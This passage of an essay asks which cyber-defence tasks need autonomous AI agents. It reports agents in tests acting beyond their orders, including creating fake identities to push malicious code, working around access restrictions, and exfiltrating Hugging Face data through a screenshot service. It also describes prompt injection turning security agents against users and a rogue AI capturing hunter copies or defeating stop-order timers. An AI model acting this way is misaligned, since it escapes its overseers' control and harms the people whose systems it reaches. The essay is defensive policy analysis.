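These safeguards may keep the predictor from acquiring goals, but its users can still have their own. The users' loop still has an advantage over a hunter/killer AI, because the predictor does nothing unless asked. If the staff stop asking it questions, the planning ends, and the predictor has no reason to resist. The advantage is much smaller if a script asks the questions and thousands of small programs carry out the answers on other people's machines, because the defender would then have to stop all those programs as well, as it would with any other hunter.

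### Agents that go beyond their orders

A hunter might also do things that nobody asked for. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, in a hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute stopped in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). One agent created fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused to accept it.

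The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' safeguards against hacking were off. It found no resulting real-world harm and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. The test conditions make the result less worrying for most uses of AI, but a hunter/killer AI would need to use the internet and would be useless if it refused to break into computers, so the test resembles its working conditions fairly closely. At the same rate, about 80 of 1,000 copies of a hunter would go beyond their orders. The real rate could be much higher or lower, because these agents were taking a test and nobody had designed them as defenders.

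Agents can also exceed their limits during ordinary work. Eurasia Review reports that on 9 October Anthropic described cases in which its Claude models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data. Several cases occurred during regular use, and Anthropic said that they had minimal effect on the outside world. According to the article, the accounts from both companies and the institute point to a risk of excessive persistence. A hunter needs that persistence because it has to keep trying after its first attempts fail. Its developers would have to train it to get past barriers that protect the rogue AI while respecting those that protect anyone else.

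The article, an opinion piece about defence, proposes a practical test of control. The people responsible must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain any significant action outside the system's authority, within the time the mission allows. In its example, a military logistics system confirms an order to stop while a program to which it had delegated some of the work keeps redirecting shipments. Before using such a system, the operators should show under stress that a stop order reaches every delegated process, and that independent records confirm it.

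A hunter on hostile machines would find this test very hard to pass, because the target may control the network that carries the stop order. One solution is to give each copy permission to run for six hours and have it shut down unless its operators renew the permission. A runaway copy would then last six hours at most, unless it had altered its own timer. But the rogue AI could shut down a well-behaved copy by blocking its messages for six hours. Cutting the permission to 10 minutes would give people tighter control, but the target would then need to block the messages for only 10 minutes. Vermeer's trade-off is hardest to avoid here, and computing power doesn't ease it.

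### Agents that the target turns

A rogue AI might also take control of the hunter. Companies often advertise AI agents as a way to check software from untrusted sources for security problems. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the research institute AI Now showed that an attacker could hide instructions in that software and get agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI to run harmful commands on the user's own computer. The agents' existing safeguards didn't prevent it.

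AI Now argues that nobody can fix prompt injection within current models, because these models can't reliably tell the data they are reading from the instructions they should follow. It advises against using AI agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It also doubts that human oversight would be enough, since people under time pressure tend to trust the machine and tire of approving its requests.

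The demonstration shows that such attacks are possible, but it doesn't measure how often they would succeed, and AI Now's advice goes further than one demonstration can support. Still, the underlying concern applies widely. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) writes that an attacker who can supply a model's input can make it misbehave, and that nobody yet knows how to eliminate the risk.

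This weakness is especially serious in a hunter, because its job is to inspect machines that an intelligent opponent controls. The rogue AI could write new text for each hunter it met and see what worked. If it had a 0.1% chance of taking over the hunter on each machine, and the defender cleared 10,000 machines, it would capture an average of 10 copies. If the attempts were independent, the chance that it captured none would be about one in 22,000. But if all copies of the hunter run on the same model, a text that works on one will probably work on many others, and the rogue AI could capture a large number at once.

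Each captured copy of the hunter would have the hacking skills the defender had given it, and perhaps credentials that other defenders trusted. A captured copy could also cause trouble between governments. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) examines how attacks that manipulate military AI might affect escalation, trust and attribution. If a captured hunter damaged a Chinese power station, investigators would find an American program there, and the American government would have to persuade them that it had lost control of the program.

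As with a log reader, a defender can limit the damage by restricting the part of the hunter that reads hostile material to writing reports. But AI Now also warns against using an agent's output to inform security decisions if the agent has read untrusted data. The same warning would apply to an AI that only makes predictions, if it learned about the target from records the target could alter.

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design might help, because it would separate the fact that somebody wrote a statement from whether the statement is true. It would also consider the writer's intentions as one possible explanation for the text. If it found a note in a log saying that a machine was clean, it would take only the note's existence as fact. A rogue AI trying to protect a copy might well have written the note, so finding it could even raise the estimated chance that the machine was compromised.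 The method would have to work against an opponent that knew about it and planted notes accordingly. A guardrail adapted from an existing language model, as Bengio and colleagues planned for the short term, might still have the weakness that AI Now found.

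## Do defences other than interdiction also need agents?

The claim that only interdiction requires an AI agent is false if any other defence requires one. Finding and repairing software flaws may be such a defence. Intruders often get in through these flaws, and researchers have built AI systems that find and repair them without human help.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 for teams to build systems that secure open-source software. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark, as Zhang, Park and colleagues describe in *SoK* (2026). Each team's system had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and ran for about 143 hours. A system earned points for proving that a flaw existed by producing an input that made the program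 crash or misbehave. It could earn three times as many for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking anything else.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 patches for real flaws. Using the competition's database, Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

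DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost per success, and that correctly judging a warning from other software counted as a success. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched, although much of that money paid for several teams to work on the same flaws.

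The systems acted without approval for almost six days. The rules strictly prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. But each system ran in an isolated network and sent its patches to the organisers for scoring, so a bad patch lost points but didn't damage anyone's live software.

The systems varied in how much open-ended planning they did. Trail of Bits divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. Theori, which came third, let language models choose most of their own steps. The two finished less than nine points apart, and Theori would have come second without its penalties for inaccurate work. Their scores are a poor test of how much planning helps, because both systems stopped working partway through the final. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin largely because its system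 kept running. A person could perhaps have restarted the other systems quickly, but the rules didn't allow it. The contest therefore shows that AI can do this work without people, but not that people couldn't do it.

Much of the work didn't require sophisticated planning either. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. The contestants' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, mostly because language models could work out from the code what a complicated input had to look like.

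Judging whether a patch was right was harder. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, proof of each planted flaw and asked it for patches. Its patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but human reviewers rejected the patches for 20 of those flaws. Some patches in their tests hid the crash without removing its cause, and one left images with the wrong colours at the edges. The agent ran on a model from early 2025, and newer models may well do better. Among the five contest teams that Zhang and colleagues compare, accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%.

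After the final, DARPA paid the teams to use their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. People were involved again, and DARPA tracked how the teams worked with the maintainers, the programmers responsible for each project.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it hadn't released to the public, so that they could find flaws in widely used software. Within weeks they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

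Claude did a lot of open-ended planning. Anthropic describes software that helps Claude map a program's code, start further agents to search it, sort their findings and write reports. But people took most of the steps that affected others. Security researchers usually reproduced each flaw, reassessed how serious it was and reported it to the maintainers, who had to design and release a patch.

The speed of patching therefore depends on people. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Companies using a different Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. Companies that owned the systems involved had the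 same advantage in takedowns.

The backlog has grown since. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of 629 patches, or about 12%. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, lists only 217 fixes for 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger. The 12% figure is a better measure of how quickly people repair the flaws they hear about, because most of the findings in the ledger had never reached a maintainer. The ledger counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as suspected flaws that nobody has checked yet. In June, Schneier (2026) had already complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to explain why.

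In October, Anthropic reduced its own part in checking findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company had found over 29,000 candidates but could review only about 6,000. Its new scanner sends findings straight to maintainers who sign up. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and judged 85 fit to disclose, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. VulnCheck reports, however, that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still to assess.

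When Anthropic's reviewers were removed, their work passed to the maintainers, who still decide what to change. The AI can plan its search and continue it for weeks, but it only tests copies of the code and writes reports. Like a threat hunter with read-only access, it can be useful without the third capacity, autonomous action.

### Attacking one's own systems

Continuous testing of one's own systems is harder to do without an agent. In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI recommends that organisations "continuously and autonomously" run their own attacking agents. These agents would try to break rules that should always hold, such as a rule that no test program can reach the internet. OpenAI argues that one check isn't enough because systems change constantly, and several harmless-looking changes made over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap.

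Testing defences can require more open-ended planning than some stages of interdiction. Emotet's uninstaller only had to check the date, and most of TrickBot's replacement servers required the same procedure as the previous one, but a tester has to find routes that nobody has thought of. In July, for example, one of OpenAI's agents used a route that few people would have put on a checklist. It got data out of Hugging Face through a public service that takes screenshots of web pages. The agent wrote a web address that contained a page of code and asked the service to open it. The code fetched the data and displayed it on the page, and the agent read it from the screenshot.

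The tester also needs persistence, to remember what it has tried as the system changes. It has to act as well, because a gap that looks open may be blocked when tested. Continuous testing therefore uses all three capacities of an AI agent.

Companies have long hired people to attack their systems, but usually for a limited time. Whether that is enough depends on how fast attackers find new gaps. Suppose a mistake opens a gap at a random moment, and a test always finds it and leads to an immediate repair. If tests are L days apart and attackers take m days on average to find the gap, with the exact time random, the chance that the attackers find it first is

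1 − (m/L)(1 − e^(−L/m)).

If attackers take 10 days on average, this is about 89% with tests every 90 days and about 5% with daily tests. If attackers take an hour, it is about 96% even with daily tests.

Scripts can test known routes every few minutes, and OpenAI is adding automated probes of this kind. But a script can report that the known routes are closed while another is open. OpenAI's repairs in early July seemed to have worked until its agents found another way out. A company can use scripts to test the known routes and people to look for new ones. This fails if attackers regularly find new routes first, in which case continuous testing might need an agent.

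OpenAI hasn't yet shown that agents can do the job. When it made the recommendation, it was still using its existing testing teams for the first assessments and working towards more autonomous testing. It also sells the kind of model that it recommends.

Testing one's own systems avoids many of the problems of sending an AI into other people's. The owner can authorise the test, exempt a fragile machine, record everything the agent does and cut off its power. There is also no break-in to justify to a foreign government. But the agent may not stay on the owner's machines. The Hugging Face attack began with agents that OpenAI was running on its own machines to test their hacking ability.

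OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that clearer instructions would help. When the company ran its models with the software and instructions from its coding product, their tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of the earlier level. This is encouraging for testing, because the models were still being asked to attack something. But limits are harder to define for an agent that is allowed to attack a whole company network.

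A safer arrangement is to let the agent attack a copy of the network that has no outside connection, and have a person decide whether to try each successful attack on the real one. But the copy won't have every mistake in the original. If an engineer opens a temporary connection on the live network and forgets to close it, an agent testing a copy made the day before will miss it.

### Recovery

Recovery can be almost entirely automatic or require weeks of planning, depending on what the defender prepared. If a machine has a good backup, a script can erase the machine, install a standard set of software, copy the data back, issue new passwords and reconnect it. OpenAI did part of this in July when it overwrote compromised machines with clean software.

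Someone still has to choose a backup from before the intrusion. One account that OpenAI's agents created on the package server went unnoticed from 26 June to 5 July, and restoring a full backup made between those dates would have restored the account too. A company that keeps daily backups for only a week would have no clean one left if it took 11 days to notice an intruder, as OpenAI did later in July. It could solve this by keeping some backups longer, which requires more storage but no AI.

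Rebuilding an unfamiliar system, by contrast, takes persistence and open-ended planning. For example, a hospital may have lost its backups and depend on laboratory software from a company that no longer exists. Nobody has a list of which programs depend on which, and every repair reveals another fault. Staff have to decide whether to restore test results or prescriptions first, then change the plan when a missing password blocks both. An AI agent that could read configuration files and try repairs overnight might save the hospital weeks.

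But people can do this work, and if they want an AI's help, they can approve each change it proposes. A damaged system generally stays as it is while they think, unless the intruder is still inside, in which case the hospital has to complete a takedown first. If the hospital had listed its programs and rehearsed a recovery every year, most of the rebuilding would have been routine and needed less planning. Patients still suffer while people work slowly, so an agent could be very valuable here, even though the hospital could recover without one.

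Disconnected backups need no AI. Someone copies the data to a drive and then unplugs it. A rogue AI can't reach an unplugged drive over a network, however well it plans, so the protection doesn't depend on detecting the AI or deciding how to respond. If the defender uses three drives in turn, two are always offline, even during copying. A defender who restores from a backup loses whatever changed since the last copy, which with weekly copies is three and a half days' work on average. An AI could still corrupt the data before anyone copied it, or persuade somebody to plug in a drive. Keeping several older copies and checking them on an isolated machine reduces both risks.

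### Does delay matter only in interdiction?

The best argument that only interdiction needs AI agents is that it faces an opponent that can exploit delay, while other defences can wait. A rogue AI may move and make ten copies of itself within a day. A software flaw stays where it is, so people can repair it slowly, and using an AI to repair it sooner is just a convenience.

But delays in repairs can help attackers too. Google's security researchers have found at least one operation that no longer needs a person to turn a newly released patch into a working attack, Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports. A patch shows attackers what was wrong with the old version, so users need to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. Attackers could presumably also use AI to find flaws that nobody has announced. The developers of OpenSSH, software for logging in to other computers,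 told users that AI tools had repeatedly found flaws that another researcher later found independently, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

Finding flaws can also be much faster than repairing them. In mid-October, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Hackaday reports that in ten days it produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Other contributors patched just over 100 flaws of this kind in the same period. OpenAI is reporting its findings to the kernel's developers, but an attacker with a similar model would keep such findings secret.

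Writing the patch faster would have saved very little time in repairing another Linux flaw that Hackaday describes. The fix changed only four lines of code, and the kernel's developers released it in mid-October, but two widely used versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still listed as vulnerable on 31 October. Meanwhile, administrators could switch off the affected feature and restart the programs that used it, or install a firewall rule that blocked an unusual type of traffic. Either measure would protect a server until the patch arrived, and neither requires an agent.

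Help Net Security reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished checking them. This helps customers who fear an attack more than a faulty patch. But if these patches fail as often as those Zhang and colleagues reviewed, many customers will install one that doesn't fix the flaw or that breaks something else.

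Defenders can also make unknown flaws harder to reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for needlessly exposed code. In OpenSSH, Claude found 4,500 lines of experimental code that strangers could reach even though the feature was off by default. The developers then made about 20% of the code unreachable to anyone who hasn't logged in. Strangers can no longer exploit even undiscovered flaws in that code, however quickly they could find them.

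Most delays in repairing flaws still don't lead to an attack. Hackaday reports that of roughly 95,000 flaws researchers catalogued in 2026, only about 200 had appeared by November on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. However, the list omits attacks that nobody has noticed, and defenders can't be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose. The proportion of flaws that attackers use could also rise as they automate more of their work.

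Speed alone can't justify the claim that only interdiction needs an agent. If a fast opponent makes an agent necessary in pursuit, an equally fast opponent could make one necessary in finding flaws or testing defences. But these tasks still differ in what the AI has to do. It can search for flaws in a copy of the code without changing anything else, and ordinary automation can install a patch on thousands of machines once people have approved it. Testing a live network is harder to reconcile with the claim, because the tester has to act on that network as well as plan.

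### Necessity, cost and other people's machines

An agent can make a defence cheaper without being necessary to it, though low cost is often cited as evidence of need. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,279 per working exploit, while the hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid people $20,000 for one. People could still do the work at the higher price. They might also find different kinds of flaws, so the cost comparison is rough.

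A defence needs an agent only if people and bounded tools would fail even with a generous budget. Finding flaws doesn't clearly meet this standard, since an AI that plans but doesn't act can do most of it. Continuous testing might meet it if attackers find new gaps within hours, no script covers those gaps, and the owner can't take the system offline. OpenAI's recommendation is a warning about such attackers, but it doesn't show how common they are.

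None of these defences needs an agent that acts on other people's systems, which would be a much stronger requirement. Owners can patch their own software, test their own networks and restore their own backups. Many neglect to do so, and Conficker spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. A defender could send an agent to patch neglected machines without the owners' permission, much as Welchia's author did with a worm. But in such cases the patch already exists, and the defender lacks the owners' cooperation, which automatic updates can often secure in advance.
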